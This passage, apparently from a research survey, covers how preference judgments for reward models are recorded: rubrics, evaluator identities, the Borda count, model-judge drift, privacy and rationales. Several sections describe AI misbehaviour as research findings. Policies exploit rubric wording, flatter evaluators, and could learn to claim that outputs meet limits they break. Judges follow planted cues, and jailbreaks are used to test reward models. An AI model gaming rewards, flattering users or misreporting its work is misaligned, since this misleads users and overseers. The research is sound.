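Evaluators can also disagree because they use different criteria. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) cite agreement rates as low as about 65% on ordinary preference comparisons. They argue that many prompts leave open what the user needs. Someone who wants a scientific answer to "Why is the sky blue?" can reasonably prefer a different response from someone who wants an explanation for a five-year-old. A bare preference label combines the evaluator's choice of criterion with their judgment under it.

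Pitis and colleagues split a reward model's error along the same line. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers and Δ̂ the reward model's estimate of it. If c is the criterion the evaluator had in mind and ĉ is the one the reward model assumes, then

|Δ - Δ̂| ≤ |Δ(c) - Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) - Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it knew the criterion. The second term is the change in its estimate caused by assuming a different criterion.

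Suppose the evaluator wanted an explanation of the seasons for a child and rated a simple answer 2 points above a technical one. The reward model, without this information, scores the answers as if the reader were a physics student and puts the technical one ahead by 1, an error of 3 points. If it scored them for a child, it would put the simple answer ahead by 1.5, an error of 0.5. A note that the answer was for a child would therefore remove 2.5 points of the error, while better judgment under the right criterion could remove only the other 0.5.

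Recording a criterion helps only if the model can judge by it. To test this, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 paired examples in which the preference reverses when the criterion changes. In one example, the user requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion is the use of nutritional and historical facts, the other is coverage of the economic effects on the food industry, and a different essay is better under each. No model can do better than chance on these pairs without the criterion. When given it, a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose correctly 86.7% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 90.1%. After further training on such examples, the smaller model reached 98.5%. The researchers made the examples easy to judge once the criterion is known, so real comparisons should be harder.

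Results on real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, show the danger of inferring criteria after a judgment. Without a criterion, the specially trained model agreed with people's choices 77.2% of the time. When GPT-4 wrote a criterion from the prompt and the two answers, agreement rose only to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had chosen, agreement rose to 90.9%. Some of that increase may reflect what the person really cared about, but a criterion written with knowledge of the choice can also just restate it. At the extreme, the criterion could be "prefers answer A", which predicts the choice perfectly without explaining it.

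Models sometimes don't apply a criterion at all. Pitis and colleagues told models to look for bad examples and rate poor answers higher. A model that followed this instruction would mostly disagree with people's ordinary preferences, but GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them in 39.3% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, and a small version of Llama 3 in 69.8%. A criterion stored next to a model's score therefore proves only that the model was given that criterion.

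### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics make better rewards. OpenAI models, guided by reference answers, wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them in one of several ways. In one version, the judge scored each criterion separately and a program calculated the weighted sum. In another, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. For comparison, other runs used a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric.

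The single rubric-guided rating worked best overall. Compared with a rating made without a rubric or reference answer, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test built from medical conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, written by physicians, so it may favor models trained on rubrics. GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions don't have this problem.

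The winning method did not record which criteria an answer had met, so the experiment is better evidence for showing criteria to the judge than for storing a separate result on each one. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, though easier to interpret. A developer could also ask the judge for a yes or no on each criterion and then an overall rating, though this would make the judgment longer.

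A second experiment helps show where the gains come from. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All three rubric versions used a single rubric-guided rating.

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
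| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a rubric written without a reference answer produced a gain of about 8 points, almost exactly as much as giving it a reference answer and no rubric. Using the reference answer to write the rubric increased the gain to 12 points. Gunjal and colleagues call even their weakest rubric method significantly better than the reference answer alone, but the difference was only 0.3 points. Human-written rubrics did no better than the best model-written ones.

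### What the list leaves out

Gunjal and colleagues also tried applying the same generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, to every prompt. These criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because they left out what each prompt required and the ways answers typically failed.

Rubrics for individual prompts have a milder form of this problem. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) points out that nobody writing a rubric in advance can foresee every pattern in a policy's outputs, and that rubrics often cover good properties better than bad ones. If the policy started ending its explanations of the seasons with invented citations, its score under the rubric above wouldn't drop, because no criterion covers them.

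This objection is weaker against a single overall score, because an evaluator who judges the whole answer can mark it down for a fault that nobody anticipated. But the evaluator may also miss the fault, and the score won't show whether they did. A developer who stores an overall verdict next to the criteria can look for gaps in them, since an answer that meets every criterion and still fails overall suggests that one is missing.

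A developer can also let the evaluators supply the criteria. In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from a public dataset of 40,821 prompts, each with two answers and written comments on each answer from up to three people. They had a model, DeepSeek-V3, turn the comments into principles marked yes or no, such as "code readability: no", and quote the words that supported each one. They kept a principle only if every other person who commented on the answer had raised a similar one, which reduced about 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time.

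The researchers then trained a reward model to take a prompt, an answer and a principle, and predict "yes" or "no". Its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They compared it with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on preferences for the same prompts and answers:

| Test of reward models | Bradley-Terry | Chosen principles | Always "accuracy of information" |
|---|---|---|---|
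| RM-Bench | 78.5 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| JudgeBench | 68.9 | 76.3 | 70.9 |

The last column is important because, in the main result, the researchers gave the reward model the principle that best suited each part of the test, which the Bradley-Terry model could not use. When they gave the reward model the same principle throughout, its lead shrank from 5.1 points to 3.4 on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench. Much of the benefit came from knowing which criterion to apply, as the error bound from Pitis and colleagues would suggest. Some of the lead remained with a single principle, so training on many criteria seems to help even when the developer later needs only one.

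Wang and colleagues also used these principles to train a policy, Qwen3-32B. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of responses to difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the Bradley-Terry model raised it to 47.5. In this experiment, the reward model that used principles also reasoned in writing before each judgment, unlike the Bradley-Terry model, so the difference can't be attributed to the criteria alone.

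The method's main drawback is that it discards so much feedback. The filter for agreement removed more than 90% of the principles. Some of these were mistakes, but others may have described real faults that only one person noticed. Wang and colleagues also removed the 13.8% of principles that an answer met only partially, because they saw no reliable way to turn "partially" into a number.

### Importance and usefulness in training

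An important criterion can have no effect on training at a given moment. Suppose all 16 answers in a GRPO group state that the Earth's axis is tilted. This criterion has the largest weight in the seasons rubric, but it adds the same amount to every reward, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's average. The same is true if none of the answers mentions the tilt. If the answers differ only in whether they mention opposite seasons, that optional point alone determines which answers become more likely. Its small weight doesn't reduce its influence, because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation.

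Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, respond with POW3R, which uses two sets of weights. The human-assigned weights still define a good answer in evaluation. For the training reward, POW3R adjusts these weights to emphasize criteria on which the policy's current outputs differ. Across three starting models and two datasets, POW3R did better than ordinary GRPO on rubric rewards in 24 of 30 comparisons. These covered both the average rubric reward and the share of prompts with an answer that met every required criterion. POW3R also reached the same performance in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps.

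To change the weights during training, the developer needs each answer's result on every criterion, at least until the reward has been calculated. Changing the weights also means that the same answer could receive a reward of 0.66 early in training and 0.5 later, so a reward stored without its weights isn't comparable with later ones.

### Errors among the highest-scored outputs

A policy can exploit a rubric because it learns to satisfy the criteria as written. For example, an answer that mentions the tilt but explains it wrongly still meets the criterion "mentions the tilt". Shan and Shao compare this to overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of its training data. Here, the policy fits the wording of the rubric, which is one imperfect description of what the developer wants.

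*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) shows that reward errors do the most damage among the highest-scored answers. Suppose the starting model's answers are spread evenly in true quality from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a perfect reward equals that quality. As in the derivation of DPO, the ideal trained policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β). With β at 0.1, about 63% of the trained policy's answers come from the original top tenth, and less than 1% come from the bottom half.

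This makes errors in ranking the best answers far more harmful than errors in ranking the worst. With a perfect reward, the trained policy's answers beat a random answer from the starting model 90% of the time. If the reward reverses the order of the bottom half, the formula in Zhang and colleagues' theorem still gives about 90%. If it reverses the top half instead, the win rate falls to about 60%. As β gets smaller, the policy concentrates even more on the highest rewards, and the win rate with the top half reversed falls towards 50%.

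The theorem applies to any reward, including a single overall rating or a Bradley-Terry score. OpenAI's summaries, described earlier, got worse when it optimized its reward model too strongly, and that model didn't use rubrics. But rubrics have particular difficulty ranking the best answers, because two very good answers often meet all the same criteria and tie. Zhang and colleagues checked how often rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences. Agreement was 66.2% on pairs of weaker answers and only 40.3% on pairs of stronger ones. It could fall below 50% because they counted ties as errors.

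Their remedy uses these ties to find missing criteria. A model compares two of the highest-scored answers, adds what distinguishes them to the rubric, and repeats the process with the new top two. For a medical prompt about a patient with serious symptoms, two excellent answers tied until the model added a criterion that the answer should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did. After four rounds, agreement on pairs of stronger answers rose to 49.2%.

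Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, another small open model, on rubrics before and after refinement. In healthcare, the initial rubrics gave it a win rate of 21.7% against a stronger version of the model, below the 25.8% it got from imitating a stronger model's answers. Rubrics refined with varied, high-quality answers raised the win rate to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the winners, so these win rates partly reflect how well Qwen learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The rise in Qwen's HealthBench score, from 0.300 to 0.351, is more independent evidence.

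With longer training on the initial rubrics, win rates and benchmark scores soon peaked and then fell rapidly. Refining the rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Recording each criterion separately can at least show which ones the policy meets increasingly often while its answers get worse.

### Rubrics that prefer weaker work

A rubric can also be wrong from the start. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes an experiment that Meta published on a research blog in September 2026. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers. Recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote replacements of about the same length and compared them with the originals, presented in both orders. Depending on which models wrote and judged, the judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the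 judges used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had written for the task, the AI-written section scored higher every time.

The overall judgments thus already favored AI-written text, and the rubric strengthened that preference. Meta found that the initial rubrics tended to reward breadth and fluent prose, and to penalize authors for deliberate omissions. It is much harder to write a criterion for knowing what to omit than to check whether a section covers a topic.

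This seems to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that rubrics helped judges of every size, especially small ones, recognize the better of two medical answers. The results may differ because the weaker answers were of different kinds. Gunjal and colleagues made theirs by editing a good answer to make it worse, so each contained a definite fault that a judge could catch by applying a criterion. Meta's replacements were polished, complete attempts at the same task, and they differed from the experts' writing mainly in what they selected and emphasized.

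Meta's solution is to revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections score higher than the model's. In a small test on 52 sections, seven rounds of revision moved the experts' average score from 4.2 points below the model's to 2.76 points above it on papers not used in the revisions. The researchers then trained a Qwen model on the new rubrics. In blind comparisons of sections from their own papers, they preferred the trained model's version 16 times and the untrained model's twice, and readers comparing stories blind preferred the trained model's 19 times to 1. On Wikipedia articles, though, the trained model's score on Meta's rubric rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where human writing scores 10.

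In their October paper, Li and colleagues propose training research agents on expert-aligned rubrics to improve the agents' writing. The method assumes that the expert's version is always better. Human readers compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so their choices don't test that assumption. If it is wrong for some sections, the revised rubrics could reward signs of human authorship instead of quality. A reader could look for such criteria only if the rubrics were recorded along with the score.

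## Recording who or what made the judgment

A completed rubric doesn't identify the evaluator who filled it in. In the seasons example, evaluator 2 called the answer incomplete. If evaluator 2 calls nearly every answer incomplete, the developer has mostly learned that this evaluator is strict. If this is the evaluator's first such complaint in 200 answers, the explanation probably has a gap. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to know which other judgments came from the same evaluator.

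A useful record identifies the evaluator and describes the conditions of the judgment:

| Evaluator | Identity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A pseudonym that stays the same across judgments, and any relevant expertise or background | The instructions and the interface |
| Language model | Name, exact version and date | The prompt, everything else in the input, and the order of the answers |
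| Program | Version of the code and of its tests | Settings, such as time limits |

An identifier such as the pseudonym P-017 reveals nothing about the person, but it links their judgments, so the developer can learn how that person judges. If the developer records only a demographic label such as "woman, 62, Brazil", which doesn't link one person's judgments, they can only guess her preferences from those of other people with the same label.

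Linking judgments to the annotators who made them allows some simple checks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures how much each annotator's judgments vary within one theme, compared with a random baseline. The annotators in its data form a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad ones to remove. Identifiers also make other fields easier to interpret. MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, includes the time spent on each judgment. Two minutes may be quick for one person and slow for another, so *ResponseRank* (2025) groups the comparisons by annotator.

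An evaluator's expertise is worth recording if it affects their judgments. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) divides an existing dataset's evaluations by the evaluator's type of expertise. Preferences within each type were as consistent as in the full mixture or slightly more so, and more consistent preferences are easier to learn.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Developers usually train one reward model on the pooled judgments of many evaluators, without any information about who made each judgment. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a judgment but isn't given to the model that learns from it. Examples include the evaluator's identity, the day of the week, a momentary lapse of attention, and the criterion the evaluator had in mind.

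In one hypothetical example, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

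A case with numbers shows the conflict. Suppose evaluators compare two answers, A and B, and each picks the one they value more:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of evaluators | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 40% of evaluators | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Average** | **0.60** | **0.94** |

The pooled comparisons favor A by 60 to 40, so a Bradley-Terry reward model scores A about 0.41 higher. But B has a much higher average value, because the smaller group strongly prefers it and the larger group barely cares which answer it gets. The reward model's scores don't reflect this difference because each comparison counts as one vote.

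With more than two answers, preference learning doesn't follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. An output's Borda count is the average chance that it beats another output:

BC(a) = (P(a preferred to b1) + ... + P(a preferred to bn)) / n

Here b1, ..., bn are the other outputs. By the theorem, the reward model scores one output above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count. This assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any output any score.

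The proof starts from the point where training can't reduce the penalty any further. At that point, the reward model's predicted wins for each output add up to the wins evaluators actually gave it. An output's predicted wins rise with its score, so an output with more actual wins must have a higher score.

Now add an answer C, which both groups value at 0.5. Each cell below gives the share of evaluators who prefer the answer in that row:

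| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | **70%** |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although 60% of evaluators still prefer A to B. This matches the average values only because the policy happened to write the third answer.

The larger group could restore A to first place by lying. If its members claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A's stays at 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. A different voting rule wouldn't solve this. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that every deterministic rule that can pick any of three or more options sometimes rewards dishonest voting, unless one voter always decides. With identifiers, a developer could at least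 notice that the people who favor A also make the odd choice of C over B.

But identifiers would not recover the average values of 0.60 and 0.94. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank outputs by average value from pooled comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Linking the comparisons would reveal a group of 60% and a group of 40%, but not how much each group cares. To learn that, the developer needs ratings or some other measure of preference strength.

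Average value isn't obviously the right goal either. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme values than an average does, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Pooling can also be harmless. If hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every output, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value.

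Identifiers do solve a related problem, which is working out what types of annotator a mixed group contains. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that pairwise labels from such a group aren't enough to determine this. Suppose half the evaluators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Anonymous comparisons therefore can't distinguish two opposed groups from a population with no pattern. But if P-017 has compared all three pairs, the identifier allows them to be combined into a ranking, and a collection of such rankings would distinguish the two cases.

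### Learning a distribution when the context is missing

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a method for data whose context nobody recorded. *Distributional preference learning* replaces the reward model's single score for each output with a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model gives each output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA - μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

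where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The reward model learns to give an output a large σ if evaluators' choices about it conflict. In a second version, it gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, people were asked to choose the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. Pooling the halves hides which instruction applied to each comparison. The researchers then used *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test paired a harmful answer with a safe one, and the jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

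| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (evenly spaced scores), both, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses a score near the bottom of each answer's range. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, because it is both helpful and dangerous, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With normal distributions, the 1st percentile is about -1.33 for the harmful answer and 0.03 for the refusal, so the refusal scores higher.

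All the improvement came from this caution, since the distributional model's mean did worse than the standard score. The researchers tested only reward models and didn't train a policy on them. Anthropic had also recorded which objective applied to each comparison, so a developer could train two reward models and combine them openly. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend their method for cases without such a record, such as when annotators have interpreted the same instructions differently without anyone noticing.

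Since 2023, several groups have collected the missing context. HH-RLHF can't support much research that depends on this context because, as *MixDPO* (2026) notes, it comes from only about 115 annotators and doesn't show who made which judgment. OpenAI's 2020 comparisons of summaries do record which annotator made each judgment. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses them and the newer PRISM dataset to test reward models that adapt to each user.

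### What datasets with evaluator identities show

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 100 without seeing the numbers. A pseudonym links each rating to a profile of the participant's background, values and wishes for AI.

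The models' ranking depended on who judged them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, because random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. Even the most popular model was US participants' first choice only 45% of the time.

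In another test, the researchers let different samples of US participants choose a model for everyone. When 100 white participants chose, the average result for the whole US population looked better than when a representative sample of 100 did, but non-white people were worse off. A developer who pooled the ratings anonymously would have seen only the better average.

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger dataset, Community Alignment, in which at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

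The same paper describes a limit on what identifiers can reveal, since knowing who made a choice is of little use if all the options are alike. In a survey of 15,000 people, preferences varied widely within each country, but the English answers of 21 models covered only 41% of them. Zhang and colleagues then tried to train models towards particular values, such as traditional ones, using PRISM's prompts and a GPT-4o judge to pick the preferred answers. With PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned models beat their starting versions only about half the time. With deliberately varied answers, they won about 70-90% of the time.

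In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person's own record improves the model they get. They brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years, and each compared four models without knowing which was which. The first was a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the second was the same model trained on everyone's PRISM preferences. The third had also learned a separate setting for each participant's identifier. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt, based on either demographics alone or a summary that included past conversations.

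| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the standard model (0-100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained with identifiers | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | -3.6 |

Most of the gain came from training on a varied group of people, and the identifiers added only about 1.5 points. Descriptions made the results worse. The version with demographics alone had an average rating of 52, compared with 65 for the model trained with identifiers. Part of this gap arose because the prompted models wrote shorter answers and participants preferred longer ones.

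*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) finds a similarly modest effect when a model predicts people's judgments. Given eight examples of a person's own past judgments, the model predicted their helpfulness judgments correctly 52.5% of the time, compared with 48.3% when the examples came from other people. For harmlessness, the figures were 50.1% and 46.0%, and predicting each person's most common label worked about as well. The evidence that identifiers help find the people a model serves badly is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help tailor answers to individuals.

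### When the evaluator is a model

A model judge can be very consistent and still be systematically wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They measured how often a judge gave the same verdict when asked again, and how much its choices depended on the order of the two answers. They calculated this position bias by showing each pair in both orders and taking the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the first answer.

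Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992, the highest in the study, where 1 is perfect. It also had the worst position bias, 0.192, meaning one position won about 69% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, since one that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves more generally that neither a judge's reliability nor its validity limits the other.

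Other judges did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a position bias of only 0.002, and no judge showed much preference for longer answers. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning for several models, which might have changed the results. Position bias can still mislead a developer who doesn't record the order of the answers. If the new policy's answer always comes before the old policy's, a judge that favors the first position will make the new policy look better than it is.

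The rest of the judge's input can also affect the score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists judges' tendencies to favor recognizable names over anonymous aliases and to side with majority opinions. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* cites earlier work in which judges followed cues planted in the metadata and never acknowledged them. If a judge could see that a famous model wrote answer B, anyone who later reads the score needs to know that.

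A judge's name doesn't identify it for long, because providers replace the model behind the name. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. They compared neighboring sizes of Qwen3 and releases of MiniMax, and only the step from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter version to the 4-billion one brought a robust improvement.

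*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version updates on essay scoring. The judges' agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five, and not always for the better, although the researchers had predicted that updates would change the judges' strictness but not their agreement. Agreement rose slightly from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by about 0.11 from 4.5 to 4.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers could test only hosted models, so they couldn't separate changes in the weights from changes in the provider's software.

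Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem by using open models with fixed weights. They distinguish three ways in which a new version can differ from the old one, which call for different remedies:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4 | 5 | 6 | |
| All scores shift | 5 | 6 | 7 | Subtract 1 |
| The order changes | 6 | 4 | 5 | Judge the old answers again |
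| The scores collapse | 5 | 5 | 5 | Don't use the new version |

The three scores in the table average 5 in the old version and in the last two cases, so a developer who checks only the average would miss the more serious changes. In the experiment, judges scored several hundred research proposals. The update from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mostly made scores more lenient. The update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 made scores collapse, with 93% of proposals getting the same one. If a developer had used the scores to select the best 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection would have changed. The new Mistral model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its scores didn't collapse on code reviews.

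Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of Mistral's scores, which is a good reason to store the exact prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitates a hidden change of judge by keeping the same model but adding an instruction to choose the lower score whenever two seem possible. A log that recorded only the model's name would not show this change.

For hosted models, even a version name may not be enough. Norman and colleagues note that providers can change the weights and software without changing the version. A developer can record the date and regularly send the judge a fixed set of test answers. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports doing this and noticing within hours when a provider restricted access to one of the judges. Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 test calls on the intended task before adopting a new version.

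A complete version record lets the developer run a judge again. But as Lyu and Rahmani (2026) point out in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, a second run won't show which intermediate decision led to the verdict, such as whether the model read the prompt as a request for step-by-step instructions. They store these decisions and use fixed rules to derive the preference label from them, so anyone can recompute the label without the model. If the model misread the prompt, the recomputed label will contain the same error.

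The record should also distinguish a person's judgments from those of a model imitating that person. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o imitated each participant using their profile. After reading the participant's four conversations, it picked their favorite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings matched their stated favorite 68.8% of the time. Storing the simulated choices under a participant's pseudonym would make the record of that person's preferences unreliable.

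### Privacy, stereotypes and flattery

An identifier links everything a person reveals while judging. One comparison of two answers reveals little about P-017, but the prompts that person wrote for 67 comparisons may mention a job, a town and an illness. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that AI agents re-identified participants in anonymized interviews that Anthropic had released. Details in open-ended answers can identify people even after someone has removed the names, and agents now do much of the searching that once took expertise and manual work.

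Background fields add to the risk of identifying someone, especially when their values are rare or appear together. *RAT-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a 30-year-old female chief executive, who is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one. An exact birth date reveals far more than a gender.

Kirk and colleagues replaced PRISM participants' IDs with pseudonyms, checked the text for personal information, and wrote terms of use that ban attempts to identify people. They acknowledge that privacy risks remain. Developers can store the list that connects pseudonyms to names separately, give age ranges instead of birth dates, and limit access to the full records. They can also publish a reduced version. *WELD* (2025), which presents a dataset on emotions at work, divides the data into four levels of sensitivity and releases only the least sensitive. It reports that at least eight records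 share each combination of potentially identifying values, above the common minimum of five.

Each of these protections has a drawback. Without the original prompts, outside researchers can't check whether a judgment was reasonable. If a developer gives everyone a new pseudonym for each release, nobody can link a person's judgments across releases, including researchers who want to see whether that person's preferences last.

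Demographic labels can also encourage stereotyping. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on many subsets of PRISM and Community Alignment to compare their predictions on judgments seen and not seen in training. On Community Alignment, the models did much worse on unseen judgments by people with at most a secondary education. These people had similar English skills and discussed similar topics to everyone else. The clearest difference was that almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, aimed at people with less education. A developer who recorded only education couldn't separate the effects of schooling from those of recruitment, and might conclude without good evidence that less educated people want different things from AI. The developer should therefore record the recruitment wave as well.

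The reward model learned the pattern from the group's prompts and choices, without ever receiving anyone's education level. Deleting that label wouldn't have prevented this.

Finally, a policy whose input identifies the evaluator can learn to flatter them. If the input includes the identifier P-017 and that person rewards agreement on politics, training will make the policy agree with them. PRISM-X gives some reason for concern, though it doesn't isolate this effect. Both trained models scored 0.5 points higher for sycophancy than the others on a ten-point scale, and participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic answers of the same length. One of those two models had no access to identifiers, so hiding the evaluator's identity doesn't prevent flattery in general.

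A developer can still keep identifiers in the record for checks while withholding them from the policy, so that it can't use them to personalize its responses. In PRISM-X, this would have lowered ratings by about 1.5 points out of 100. Participants seem more comfortable with methods that learn from explicit feedback than with methods that guess their preferences. On average, they rated the acceptability of methods based on their own ratings and stated preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history.

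## Recording the reasons given for a judgment

Evaluator 3 in the seasons example called answer A inaccurate, and the table of yes and no answers doesn't show why. A *rationale* fills this gap. It states in words what in this particular output led to the judgment, and researchers often call it a critique when it lists faults. It is easy to confuse with other facts about the same judgment:

| | Evaluator 3's judgment of answer A |
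|---|---|
| Criterion result | Accurate: no |
| Rationale | One phrase implies that the tilted half is warmer because it is closer to the sun |
| Correction | Write that sunlight strikes the tilted half more directly |
| Process | Whatever actually caused evaluator 3 to answer "no" |

A criterion result records a verdict on one aspect of an answer, while a rationale cites the words given as the reason for the verdict. A correction provides better wording but can leave the fault unstated, so the reader has to work it out. How the evaluator actually reached the verdict may differ from what any of these records show. Evaluator 3 may have noticed the phrase about distance, or may have been annoyed by the answer's length and then looked for a fault. A rationale is *faithful* if it describes the real causes of the verdict.

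### When reasons and verdicts come apart

An evaluator can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred answer B because answer A broke the limit, never named the product and used hashtags. Two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. o3 counted the characters and noticed the missing name. o3-mini praised B's emojis and its heading, which said the ads were under 100 characters, but didn't check whether they were. A preference label would be the same for both judgments. A policy trained on judgments like o3-mini's could learn to say that its ads are within the limit even when they aren't.

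The same reason can also support opposite verdicts. "It explains the geometry in detail" can count for or against an answer depending on the reader, so the developer needs to know the criterion as well as the reason.

People can give reasons for choices they never made. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then asked them to explain their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking for the explanation. Most people didn't notice that they had been given the face they rejected, and explained why they had picked it. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so those features can't have caused the choice.

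### How reasons enter a reward model

The simplest method is to collect written justifications and train a model to imitate them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) released what they believe was the first public general-purpose preference dataset with justifications written by people. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers, said how much better one was, and explained their choice. The explanations averaged about 100 words. The researchers dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed too much or had no clear overall preference, which left 7,118 pairs.

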